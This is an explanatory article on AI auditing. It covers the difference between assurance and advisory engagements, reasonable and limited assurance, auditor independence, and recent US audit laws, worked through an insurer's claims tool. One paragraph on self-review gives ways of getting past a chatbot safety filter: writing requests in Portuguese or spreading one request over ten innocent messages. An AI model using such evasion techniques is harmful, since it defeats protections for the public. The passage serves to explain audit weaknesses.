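# Auditing AI systems: scope, assurance and advisory work, and testing whether a model does its job

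## What is an AI audit?

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. The systems range from formulas that rank job applicants to the large language models behind chatbots. Auditors include accountants, consultants, university researchers and journalists.

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring major developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a state register of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

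According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and lawmakers who write "audit" may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people who can see the data. People therefore learn very little from hearing that a product was audited until they know who examined what, and against which standard.

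### The parts of an audit

Suppose an insurer receives thousands of small claims for cracked phones and lost suitcases. Its claims tool reads each claim and either pays it at once or refers it to a person. The tool's stated purpose is to pay only claims that a trained assessor would pay, with fewer than 2% of automatic payments wrong. If the tool pays 10,000 claims in a quarter, an assessor who reviewed them all should reject fewer than 200.

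Suppose the insurance regulator wants to know whether this is true, and the insurer engages an outside firm, the auditor, to find out. The insurer is the auditee, the organisation accountable for the system the firm examines. The regulator is the intended user, the reader the auditor writes for. An audit can have several intended users. Under the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, an auditor's findings and recommendations may go to the auditee, the public or a regulator, and may also serve as evidence in court.

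The system is the version of the claims tool that the audit covers. The criteria are the benchmarks the auditor judges it against, here the trained assessor's decision and the 2% limit. Without criteria, the firm could describe the tool but would have no basis for concluding that it does its job. Evidence is whatever the firm gathers to support its conclusion, such as payment records, a sample of claims that assessors decide from scratch, software logs, and interviews with the staff who handle referrals.

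An audit ends with a report, which must give the conclusion and enough detail about the work for an outsider to judge it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes six things to disclose: who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the resources and access the auditor had, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Most of the evaluation reports it examined left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Lawmakers now require some of these disclosures. In California, a registered auditor must give the auditee a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the registry law, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In Illinois, the report must also list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*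 (2026), an analysis for California legislators.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and impact assessments

Much of an auditor's work resembles work that goes by other names. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, defines four useful terms. An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is an assessment that aims to give somebody assurance, though the level of assurance can vary.

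When a data scientist at the insurer works out that 1.4% of March's automatic payments were wrong, she has carried out an evaluation. Her figure may become evidence in an audit once an auditor has checked how she picked the claims and who decided which payments were wrong.

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to discover how it fails. At the insurer, they might send in doctored photographs or claim for the same broken phone five times under different names. A trick that works reveals a weakness, but not how often wrong payments happen in ordinary business. If none of the tricks works, the insurer knows only that these attackers did not succeed in the time they had. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) sorted hundreds of assessment methods partly by their scope, with exploratory red-teaming at the broad end and tests of a single metric at the narrow end.

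Impact assessments and audits produce different kinds of results. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an effective external audit must determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that its readers can act on it. An impact or risk assessment has an open-ended result, typically a list of risks ranked by priority, with reasons for the ranking. The insurer's impact assessment might record that customers without a smartphone cannot send photographs, and that assessors who see only difficult claims may become worse at judging easy ones. These findings are useful, but they are not criteria that the tool can pass or fail. An auditor can still use the assessment to see where problems are likely or, where a law requires an impact assessment, check the assessment itself.

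### Internal and external audits

Lam and colleagues define an external audit as one conducted by an independent party outside the audited organisation, and an internal audit as a form of self-assessment. They also count work by outside contractors as internal if the contractors lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. An audit by a consultancy that depends on the insurer for most of its income would probably be internal by this definition. An external auditor can still be paid by the company it audits, as financial auditors are, and Lam and colleagues accept this arrangement for AI where strict safeguards surround it.

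In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that an internal audit's value for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that conducts it. When a product team examines its own product, he would rather not call it an audit. Bogen describes the general tradeoff as one between access and credibility. The insurer's internal audit department can open any claim file at any time, which no outsider can do, but its staff are paid by the company they are judging. That may be enough for a board that wants early warning of trouble, but a regulator who already doubts the insurer will want an outside auditor.

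### A model, an application or an organisation

"The AI system" can mean several things, so an auditor has to know which one they are examining. Diakopoulos distinguishes the technical model, the application through which people interact with it, and the governance around both. In the claims tool, the model scores each claim by how likely a trained assessor would be to pay it. The application includes the form that customers fill in, the threshold above which the tool pays, and the link to the bank. The governance includes the insurer's rules about who may change the threshold and what managers must do when errors rise.

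An application can produce bad results even if its model is good. If a manager lowers the threshold in a busy week to clear a backlog, wrong payments go up although the model has not changed, and a test of the model alone would miss the problem. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. To avoid this error, they want auditors of frontier developers to look at the entire company, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions, and the AI systems it uses only in-house.

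According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered audits in the June 2026 draft of SB 813, one of California's two AI audit laws, included audits of an AI system or model to verify that it complied with state law. By September, both laws defined a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes or systems" that compliance requires, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Under that wording, an auditor could apparently do much of the job by examining a company's procedures, with little testing of the model's outputs. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, had asked for more in 2024. It said auditors should at least be able to evaluate claims about a system's fitness for purpose and its performance, as well as claims about processes and controls.

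### Where the practice comes from

AI auditors have borrowed from four older trades. The best known is financial audit. Investors and lenders cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an independent accountant does it and gives an opinion they can rely on. AI auditors took from financial audit the rules on independence, the use of accepted criteria that exist before the audit begins, and the auditee's duty to open its records. Lam and colleagues explicitly model their framework on financial audit.

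IT audit developed alongside financial audit after companies moved their ledgers onto computers. Accountants who relied on a program's figures needed to know who could change the program, whether anyone tested the changes, and whether a log recorded them. The same kind of questions apply to the claims tool, such as who can change its threshold and whether the change leaves a record.

Banks contributed model validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected for its intended purpose. They had long used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and in 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, on how banks should evaluate such models. People other than the model's builders examine its design and data and compare its predictions with what later happened. Lam and colleagues classify these evaluations as internal audits. Of the four trades, model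 validation comes closest to testing whether a model does its job.

The fourth source is social science rather than accounting. In the 1960s, during the civil rights movement, American social scientists began running audit studies to test whether employers and lenders were obeying the new laws against discrimination. In a typical design, researchers send out pairs of applicants who match in everything relevant except race, and compare the answers they get. They do not ask the employer for permission. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces AI auditing to these studies and gives an early case. American Airlines had built SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents, in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics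 Board opened an investigation in 1983, and American's president answered, in effect, that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. The Board eventually banned such "display bias".

HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of a recent book on AI auditing, describes an audit of Life Years from Transplant, a statistical system for deciding which patients should be first in line for a kidney. Auditors measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography and race, and their findings led to a debate about who should get the chance to live longer.

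### Three definitions and a quarrel about access

These different origins partly explain why specialists still define an AI audit differently. Lam and colleagues, who start from financial audit, define a "criterion audit" as an independent external evaluation, based on criteria, of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework such as a law. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that information is accurate or that standards are being met. Their audit examines an organisation, whereas a criterion audit examines a system. Their definition also lets an auditor check a company's own claims where no law or standard applies, so an auditor could check the insurer's 2% promise as it stands.

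*Auditing AI* (2026), a book by eleven scholars, lawyers and policy specialists writing as the Marquand House Collective, gives the widest definition. As quoted by Diakopoulos, it defines an audit as any careful, methodical check of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that attach to an AI system. Those expectations could be a customer's as well as the company's or a legislator's. The definition does not specify who the auditor must be or require a verdict. Matias (2026), one of the eleven, uses "audit" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably in *Book: Auditing AI*, though Brundage and colleagues carefully distinguish them.

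Definitions differ most sharply on whether outsiders can audit a system. Metaxa, who also co-wrote the book, told Penn Engineering that an AI audit is a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals", and that auditors typically work without the company's consent. Lam and colleagues require formal access. They follow earlier researchers in holding that oversight without adequate access is not, by convention, an audit, although they grant that it exposes real flaws and can shame companies into fixing them. They also point out that the journalists whose work scholars cite as exemplary audits usually call it analysis or investigation. Brundage and colleagues leave access out of their general definition but include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of frontier AI auditing. They argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions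 of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, and that some models are never released outside the company.

Outsiders have still made findings without access to a model's internals. Metaxa's group put thousands of questions about abortion law to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and compared the answers with the law in each US state. Accuracy averaged around 78%, but it fell as low as 44% in North Dakota, which has heavy restrictions, and reached 99% in Vermont, which has few. Looking inside the models might have helped explain the pattern, but it would not have made the finding any firmer, because the study was about the answers users receive.

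Nobody in this dispute prefers less access, and Metaxa hopes that regulators will one day require companies to hand over data, as they do in financial audits. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "audit", and it is probably more useful to ask what claim is being examined. An outsider can audit a claim about outputs that outsiders can collect and judge. For example, a consumer group could gather customers' experiences of the claims tool and show that people in some districts wait longer because the tool refers more of their claims. It could not check the 2% figure, because customers who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain and the insurer holds the files that would reveal the mistake.

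## How does an assurance audit differ from an advisory engagement?

The insurer with the claims tool could hire the same outside firm for two different jobs. In an assurance engagement, the firm tells the regulator whether the tool keeps within its 2% limit for wrong payments, and the regulator can rely on that conclusion. In an advisory engagement, the firm helps the insurer's head of claims reduce the error rate, and it owes its answer only to the insurer. The same people might do both jobs using the same payment records, but accountants and internal auditors have written separate rules for each, and AI auditors have borrowed much of their vocabulary from those rules.

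### The professional definitions

The Institute of Internal Auditors is the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) defines assurance as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence about an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes, compared with established criteria. In advisory services, internal auditors give advice "without providing assurance or taking on management responsibilities", and they agree the nature and scope of that advice with the people who will receive it. Typical examples are advising on the design of a new system, training staff, and leading a discussion about risks. The same internal audit department does both kinds of work, so readers can't tell from an auditor's job title whether a report contains assurance or advice.

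The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) shows that some of this wording is recent. In 2017, the Institute used the term "consulting services" and had no separate definition of assurance. The phrase "without providing assurance" is also new.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has an international standard for external auditors, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information. An assurance engagement on an AI system would normally fall under it. The IAASB defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria. The conclusion must be designed to increase the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the thing measured. The standard is still in force, and IAASB (2026) amendments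 on the use of outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. These amendments will matter to any accounting firm that brings in data scientists to test a model.

According to the IAASB, the practitioner and the client agree on the nature and scope of consulting work, and generally only the client uses the result. The Board treats any service that meets the definition of an assurance engagement as assurance rather than consulting, so a firm cannot avoid the stricter rules by calling the work "advisory" in the contract.

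The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Statement on Standards for Consulting Services* (1995) distinguishes consulting from attest work, the American term for this kind of assurance. In attest work, an accountant gives a conclusion on the reliability of a written assertion that someone else has made and is responsible for. A consultant develops their own findings, conclusions and recommendations. Advisory services are one of the six kinds of consulting listed in the standard. Another is implementation, in which the accountant carries out a plan, for example by installing a computer system. An American consultant may therefore help build a system as well as comment on it, which makes it harder for the same firm to judge that system later.

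### The five elements of an assurance engagement

The IAASB lists five elements that every assurance engagement has: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

The three parties are the practitioner (in the example, the firm), the responsible party (the insurer) and the intended users (the regulator). The insurer may be one of the intended users but cannot be the only one. The users can still belong to the same organisation as the responsible party, as when senior managers commission assurance on something that junior managers run. An internal audit department can therefore give assurance to a board.

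The subject matter must be something people can identify and measure consistently. The quarter's automatic payments qualify, because the insurer has a record of each one and assessors can decide each claim again. The criteria must be suitable, and the intended users must be able to see them. The regulator could not interpret any percentage the firm gave it without knowing that "wrong" meant "a trained assessor would have refused the claim".

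Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more evidence does not necessarily make up for poor quality. For example, 1,000 payments chosen by the claims department would probably be worse evidence than 300 that the firm drew at random.

The assurance report must be in writing. The IAASB does not let practitioners report only orally or with a symbol, so a seal on a website must be accompanied by a full report that readers can easily access.

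Practitioners have to consider most of this before they accept the work, and they must expect to be able to get the evidence they need. If the insurer refused in advance to open the files on paid claims, and the firm believed it could not reach a conclusion as a result, the firm could not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law required it to.

### How the two kinds of work differ

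The AICPA's *Comparing Attest and Consulting Services* (1993), a guide for practitioners, warns that the subject matter does not determine whether an engagement is assurance or advisory work, and that accountants cannot depend on clients to know which they need. For example, checking that software does what it should could be either.

In advisory work, the client sets the objectives and the consultant must pursue them honestly and objectively. The two can change the objectives during the engagement. An assurance client also agrees terms with the firm, but has much less control afterwards because the practitioner decides which procedures to carry out and how far to take them. Suppose the insurer hears halfway through that the error rate looks like 3%, and asks the firm to turn the audit into a consulting project. Under the IAASB's rules, the firm must refuse unless there is a reasonable justification,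 such as a real change in what the regulator needs. Even if the change is justified, the firm may not disregard the evidence it already has.

Advice usually involves two parties, the adviser and the client, while assurance involves at least one more, such as a regulator who will rely on the report. An adviser can leave a lot out when the client is, for example, a head of claims who knows her own tool and can call with questions. A regulator has only the report, so an assurance practitioner has to state the criteria and describe the work in it.

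The AICPA guide describes consultants as drawing on general business principles, subjective experience, analysis and inference. They need no fixed benchmark. An experienced consultant could correctly tell the insurer that its referral screen is confusing, even though no standard for referral screens exists. In attest work, by contrast, the criteria must let competent people who use them reach materially similar results.

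Assurance and advisory work have different rules on evidence, though both kinds of report may contain percentages. All AICPA members need enough relevant data to give their conclusions or recommendations a reasonable basis. In consulting, however, the client may limit how much data the accountant gathers, and the accountant may accept that limit. For example, the head of claims could ask the firm to spend three days on the problem, interview five assessors and read 50 files, which might be plenty for useful advice. An assurance practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must say so in the conclusion or withdraw. Assurance practitioners must also be independent, meaning free of relationships that could appear to bias them, whereas American consultants need only be objective.

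A consultant reports findings and recommendations, either orally or in writing. The main part of an assurance report is the practitioner's conclusion. The IAASB allows practitioners to add recommendations to a longer report, provided they keep the recommendations clearly separate from the conclusion and do not let them weaken it.

After an advisory engagement, the client may follow the recommendations, shelve them or tell nobody about them. An assurance engagement gives the intended users a conclusion they can use in making their own decisions. The regulator, for example, might let the insurer keep using the tool or order it to send every claim to a person. The firm does not make that decision, and the insurer cannot get a more favourable conclusion by disagreeing with the firm.

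### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they reduce the risk of giving a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Some risk remains because they test samples, exercise judgement and work with evidence that is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, they do less work and accept a higher risk. The assurance must still be "meaningful", which the IAASB explains as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree clearly more than inconsequential.

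To give reasonable assurance on the claims tool, a firm might draw a large random sample of payments and have assessors decide the claims afresh. It would also study the insurer's controls over its own error figures, and test whether those controls worked if it planned to rely on them. For limited assurance, it might interview the staff, compare the quarter's error figures with earlier ones, and check a smaller sample. If a practitioner doing limited-assurance work comes to believe that the claim being checked may be materially misstated, they have to keep investigating until they can decide whether it is.

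The two levels lead to differently worded conclusions. "Material" means large or serious enough to change an intended user's decision. The wordings below adapt the IAASB's model phrases to the claims tool.

| Conclusion | When the firm gives it | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The evidence supports the insurer's statement | In our opinion, the insurer's statement that fewer than 2% of automatic payments were wrong is, in all material respects, fairly stated. |
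| Limited assurance | A shorter investigation turned up no reason to doubt the statement | Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the insurer's statement is not fairly stated in all material respects. |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, but it affects only part of the subject | Except for payments on lost suitcases, the insurer's statement is fairly stated. |
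| Adverse | The problem is material and pervasive | The insurer's statement is not fairly stated. |
| Disclaimer | The firm could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole subject | We do not express a conclusion on the insurer's statement. |

The double negative in the limited form is deliberate. The firm is telling the regulator that it did a certain amount of work and found no reason to disbelieve the statement, not that the statement is true. How much the regulator should rely on this depends on how thoroughly the firm looked, which varies greatly. Limited assurance ranges from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and the IAASB says that practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify it. The conclusion alone would not show whether the firm spent a week on interviews or a month on testing, so a limited-assurance report normally describes the work in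 more detail than a reasonable-assurance report does.

The two levels of assurance differ little when the conclusion is adverse. The IAASB gives the same model wording for both, because a firm that has established a serious error does not need the cautious phrasing. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale for frontier developers, the AI Assurance Levels.

### Who does the measuring

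Assurance engagements also differ in who measures the system. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, usually the auditee, measures it and the practitioner checks the result. If the firm examines the data scientist's 1.4% figure for March, it is doing attestation. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the system. For example, if the insurer had not calculated an error rate, the firm itself would draw a sample of claims, have them decided again and report the rate.

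The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements, so practitioners have to adapt them for direct engagements. A firm also cannot change an engagement from one type to the other afterwards. If the firm measured the error rate, the engagement remains direct even if the insurer later signs a statement taking responsibility for the figure.

Attestation has an advantage for the regulator, because the auditee must have a reasonable basis for its figure before the auditor arrives. The IAASB states explicitly that the auditor's work does not replace the auditee's own process. An insurer that has gone through this can presumably measure its errors again next quarter without the auditor. A direct engagement is more practical when the auditee has no figure of its own. Many companies that use AI have probably never measured whether it does its job, and they may not start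 soon. The auditor also chooses the method of measurement, so the auditee has less opportunity to pick a flattering one. However, nobody independently checks the auditor's figure.

### The same finding written twice

Suppose the firm draws a random sample of 2,000 of the 10,000 payments that the tool made between July and September. Assessors who decide the claims from scratch refuse 60 of them, or 3%. With a sample of this size the rate for the whole quarter very probably lies between about 2.3% and 3.8%, so an unlucky draw is not a good explanation for missing the 2% limit. An assurance report to the regulator might put it like this:

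> We examined the insurer's statement that fewer than 2% of the payments its claims tool made automatically from July to September were wrong. A payment is wrong if a trained assessor would have refused the claim. Assessors reviewed a random sample of 2,000 of these payments and would have refused 60, or 3%. In our opinion, the insurer's statement is not fairly stated.

The firm could take the same finding to the head of claims as advice:

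> About 3% of the payments we reviewed were wrong. Of the 60 errors, 41 were phone claims in which the customer had sent an old photograph. We suggest that the tool refer phone claims to an assessor when the photograph has no date. This would probably bring the error rate below 2%, but add about 700 referrals a quarter. You may want to try it for a month first.

The first version would be of little use to the head of claims. She may already have suspected the error rate, and the report contains no advice on what to change. The regulator would find the second version awkward because it includes the 3% but nothing about the insurer's promise or whether it was kept. It also leaves out how the firm chose the payments. The sample in this example was random, but an adviser could properly have used files that the claims department handed over, and the figure might then be a poor guide to the other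 payments.

They also cover different periods. The assurance conclusion covers July to September, and under ISAE 3000 a practitioner gives no conclusion on whether a process will keep working afterwards. The advice is mostly about the future, and its forecast of a new rule's effect is the consultant's judgement.

An internal auditor at the insurer would describe the same assurance result in the IIA's slightly different terms. The gap between the 2% limit and the 3% rate is a "finding". The "engagement conclusion" is the auditor's judgement of all the findings together, and it should indicate whether performance was satisfactory.

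### Agreed-upon procedures, readiness assessments and blended work

An agreed-upon-procedures engagement resembles assurance but isn't a form of it. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of tests in advance, sometimes together with the people who will use the results. The practitioner then carries out the tests and reports the facts without a conclusion. For example, the insurer, the regulator and the firm might agree that the firm will take 500 payments from August and have two assessors decide each claim again. The firm would then report that the assessors refused 15. The regulator would have to decide whether that is acceptable and whether 500 payments from one month were the right thing to check.

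An agreed list of tests can suit a regulator whose own experts know exactly what they need to find out. It is riskier for a reader who assumes that the firm chose the tests. An assurance practitioner who finds something unusual in the files might have to extend the work, whereas a practitioner following an agreed list has no such general duty under the IAASB's description of the two services.

A readiness assessment helps an organisation find out what it still lacks before an audit. The IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment* (2024) is an example from internal auditing. It goes through the new requirements in the 2024 standards, explains each change and gives examples of documents that could show conformance. The IIA describes it as a supplement to a department's existing quality programme. A readiness assessment of the claims tool might reveal that the software keeps no record of changes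 to the payment threshold, or that nobody has written down what counts as a wrong payment. The insurer could then fix both problems before the audit. A consultant who does this work for the insurer is giving advice, and "ready for audit" is a prediction of how the audit will go.

Internal auditors can also combine assurance and advisory work. The third part of the IIA's AI Auditing Framework, published in 2018, describes "advisory, assurance, or blended" services. The framework has three components (AI strategy, governance and the human factor) and seven narrower elements, including data quality, ethics and measuring performance.

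Performance metrics show how internal auditors could blend advice and assurance. While an organisation is planning an AI system, they can run working sessions and advise on which metrics would be useful to managers and the board, but they must not set or own the metrics. Once the system is in use, they give assurance over the operators' controls and over the staff who oversee the operators. At the insurer, an internal auditor could point out during planning that the claims department needs a definition of a wrong payment. The department would have to choose the definition and the 2% limit. A year later, the auditor could report to the board on whether the department's checks on the tool were working.

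The IIA's *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing* now describes the framework as practical guidance on the governance, management and auditing of AI, including an organisation's AI strategy and the maturity of its governance. ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, points out that the IIA's standards do not require internal auditors to validate AI models technically. It argues that most AI risk lies in governance, accountability and human oversight, and advises auditors to start there. That may be sensible for a department with no data scientists, but an auditor who followed this advice could give honest assurance that the claims tool has a named owner and a sound policy without ever finding out how many of its payments are wrong. Readers of the audit report could easily miss that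 the error rate was not checked.

Firms that combine advice and assurance in one project have to document the two separately. ISAE 3000 applies only to the assurance portion of a larger engagement, and the AICPA's 1993 guide tells accountants to issue separate reports.

### When advice is the better choice

The same guide includes a case that resembles many AI purchases. A company has hired an accountant to help it choose and install a computer system. A vendor states in writing that its payroll software correctly withholds tax in several jurisdictions. The company has had trouble with this kind of withholding, and asks the accountant for written assurance that the vendor's statement is correct.

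The AICPA says the company does not strictly need assurance, because nobody outside the company will read the report and the accountant can address the worry without a formal conclusion. The accountant should therefore explain the difference between the services, including the extra cost of assurance, and let the company choose. If the company still wants assurance, the accountant tests the vendor's statement against the tax authorities' rules, using a representative two-week payroll. If not, the accountant can report that the software appears to meet the company's specifications, where research and testing support this, but should give no conclusion on the vendor's claims. An insurer choosing between two claims tools for its own use is in much the same position, because it needs help deciding and has no third party to convince.

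Advice also makes more sense than assurance before a system is finished. Until the claims tool has made some payments, an assurance practitioner has none to sample and could conclude only on something narrower, such as the results of a trial. An adviser can already help, for example by persuading the developers to record every change to the threshold while this is still easy to build in.

Another reason, common in AI, is a lack of suitable criteria. According to a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, summarised in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, this is one of the more prominent obstacles to AI assurance. People want AI systems to be fair and explainable, but without a frame of reference any conclusion on these qualities is open to individual interpretation. If the insurer asked for an audit of whether its tool "treats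 customers fairly", there would be a few options under the IAASB's framework. The firm could narrow the audit to something that has suitable criteria, such as whether customers in different districts wait equally long, or it could find or develop other criteria. The insurer could also ask for consulting or agreed-upon procedures instead. Dropping from reasonable to limited assurance would not help, because the suitability of criteria does not depend on the level of assurance.

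There is also little point in paying for assurance on a claim the auditee already knows is false. An insurer whose own figures put the error rate at 6% needs to repair the tool. Once it believes the repair has worked, a regulator who doubts that will need assurance, not just advice.

### Advice presented as an audit

Buyers can't tell from the word "assurance" alone whether a provider follows professional standards. According to the joint report that Accounting Today describes, technology consultancies and internal audit teams perform some of the services called assurance, and they may not follow the standards that bind accountants. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audit", because "AI audit" could also mean a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. But she adds that "assurance"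 is a regulated term in many cases, so her company calls its product an "evaluation report".

The IAASB tells practitioners not to use "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in a report on non-assurance work, and not to include statements that readers could mistake for an assurance conclusion. A consultancy that hasn't agreed to follow the IAASB's standards can ignore this, unless local law restricts the words.

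Suppose the developer of the claims tool wants to sell it to a second insurer and presents a consultant's report as an independent audit. The report is competent and everything in it is true. The buyer will still probably assume that the consultant was working for readers like itself rather than for the developer, and that the consultant decided what to examine. In fact, the developer may have excluded the hardest claims, as a consulting client is entitled to do. When the buyer reads that the tool "appears to meet specifications", it may take this for an opinion backed by sufficient evidence. It also can't tell whether an earlier draft was more critical, or whether the developer stopped the project with one consultant and hired another.

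The buyer may also be wrong about who has checked the consultant. American accounting firms have quality management standards, and other accountants periodically review their work, but these checks do not cover everything a firm does. For instance, an AICPA official told the Journal of Accountancy that neither the standards nor peer review applies when accountants prepare financial statements as part of consulting work. A technology consultancy may never have been subject to such checks.

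## Can an auditor who has advised the developer still give assurance?

In the earlier example, the firm suggested that the insurer's claims tool refer phone claims to an assessor when the photograph has no date. Suppose the head of claims took this advice, and a year later the regulator wants assurance that the tool keeps within its 2% limit. The firm knows the tool better than any competitor, but it would be giving an opinion on a procedure it proposed. Under most current rules, whether the firm can give this assurance depends on how much of the audited system is its own work and who in the firm would do the audit.

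### Four threats to independence

Self-review is the risk that auditors judge their own earlier work too kindly. They may do so out of pride, or because it is awkward to tell a client that last year's advice was poor. But an honest auditor can also fail by repeating an old assumption. The consultants who designed the photograph rule assumed that dated photographs were genuine. If customers have since learnt to add false dates, the same consultants may well tell the assessors to accept dated photographs, and the audit will miss the fraud for the same reason the rule does.

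An auditor who helped write the developer's tests has a similar problem. For example, a consultant might help a chatbot developer write 1,000 requests for help with crimes, and the developer might then adjust its safety filter until it blocks 990 of them. If the consultant returns as the auditor and runs the same requests, the filter will block 99% of them, which mainly shows that the developer tuned it on this test. The consultant could write new requests, but would probably draw on the same ideas about how criminals ask for things. Someone who had never seen the list might write in Portuguese, or spread one request over ten innocent-looking messages.

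Auditors have a financial interest when their conclusion could affect their income. They may own shares in the developer, but the hope of further work is probably more common. A firm that audits a recruitment tool for $50,000 and would like to sell the same client a $400,000 monitoring system has a reason not to fail the tool. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on this from other industries. Financial auditors tended to produce poorer audits when clients were willing to buy other services from them later, and private emissions-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. However, a study of expert reports for takeover targets found that cross-selling did not affect the reports' quality.

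Auditors more readily accept explanations from people they know. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that Raji and colleagues cite, monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. AI auditors also return to the same clients. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers a platform from the hiring company pymetrics, and its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers what appears to be the same platform under a new owner, Harver. Two audits by the same firm are not evidence of leniency, and a returning auditor has less to learn about the system.

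Clients can also put pressure on auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before release. The same article describes an audit by the consultancy ORCAA of one HireVue hiring test for early-career candidates. HireVue, which sells hiring software, then announced in a press release that its predictions "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. Raji and colleagues write that HireVue controlled the audit's scope, but HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. ORCAA's founder said she could not comment, so the public heard about the audit mostly from HireVue, which had paid for it.

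### The rules on earlier work

The international ethics code for accountants allows some assurance after advice. Accountants must identify the threats, judge how serious they are, and remove them, reduce them with safeguards such as a separate team, or turn the work down. They may not make management's decisions about anything they will later assess. The firm might therefore be able to audit the claims tool with different staff if the head of claims herself decided to adopt the photograph rule. It could not do so if one of its partners had been approving changes to the payment threshold.

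The IIA's 2024 standards presume that internal auditors lack objectivity if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This waiting period does not apply to auditors who only advised on the activity. In that case, the head of internal audit has to confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and choose the staff accordingly.

New York City's rule is stricter about past work. Employers there need a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Nobody who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing a tool may audit it. The auditor also may not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee does not disqualify the auditor.

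Under California's auditor-registry law, AB 1405, registered auditors may not evaluate anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee, according to the text on CalMatters. They also may not audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as one. Individuals who worked for the auditee on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. They may not seek or discuss a job with the auditee during the audit.

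A waiting period of this kind is called a cooling-off period. The March 2026 draft in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) had another one, which barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The signed law has no such ban, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the auditee days after delivering the report. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions for frontier developers, because someone who hopes to join a company soon has a reason to please it.

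It is unclear under the California law whether giving advice disqualifies an auditor. A consultant who only suggested the photograph rule could argue that the insurer designed and implemented it, although the broader clause on relationships might still apply. The law also requires the auditor's report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency, so an auditor who returns the next year may have to judge a repair that they proposed.

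California's law treats licensed accountants as meeting its list if they comply with their own professional standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. An accounting firm and a specialist AI laboratory could therefore audit the same developer under different independence rules.

### The pymetrics audit

In 2020 the start-up pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its hiring software. Applicants played short games, and a model recommended those who played like the employer's best current staff. The company said its models complied with the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that the lowest pass rate of any group should be at least 80% of the highest. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers checked this claim and what they agreed with the company beforehand.

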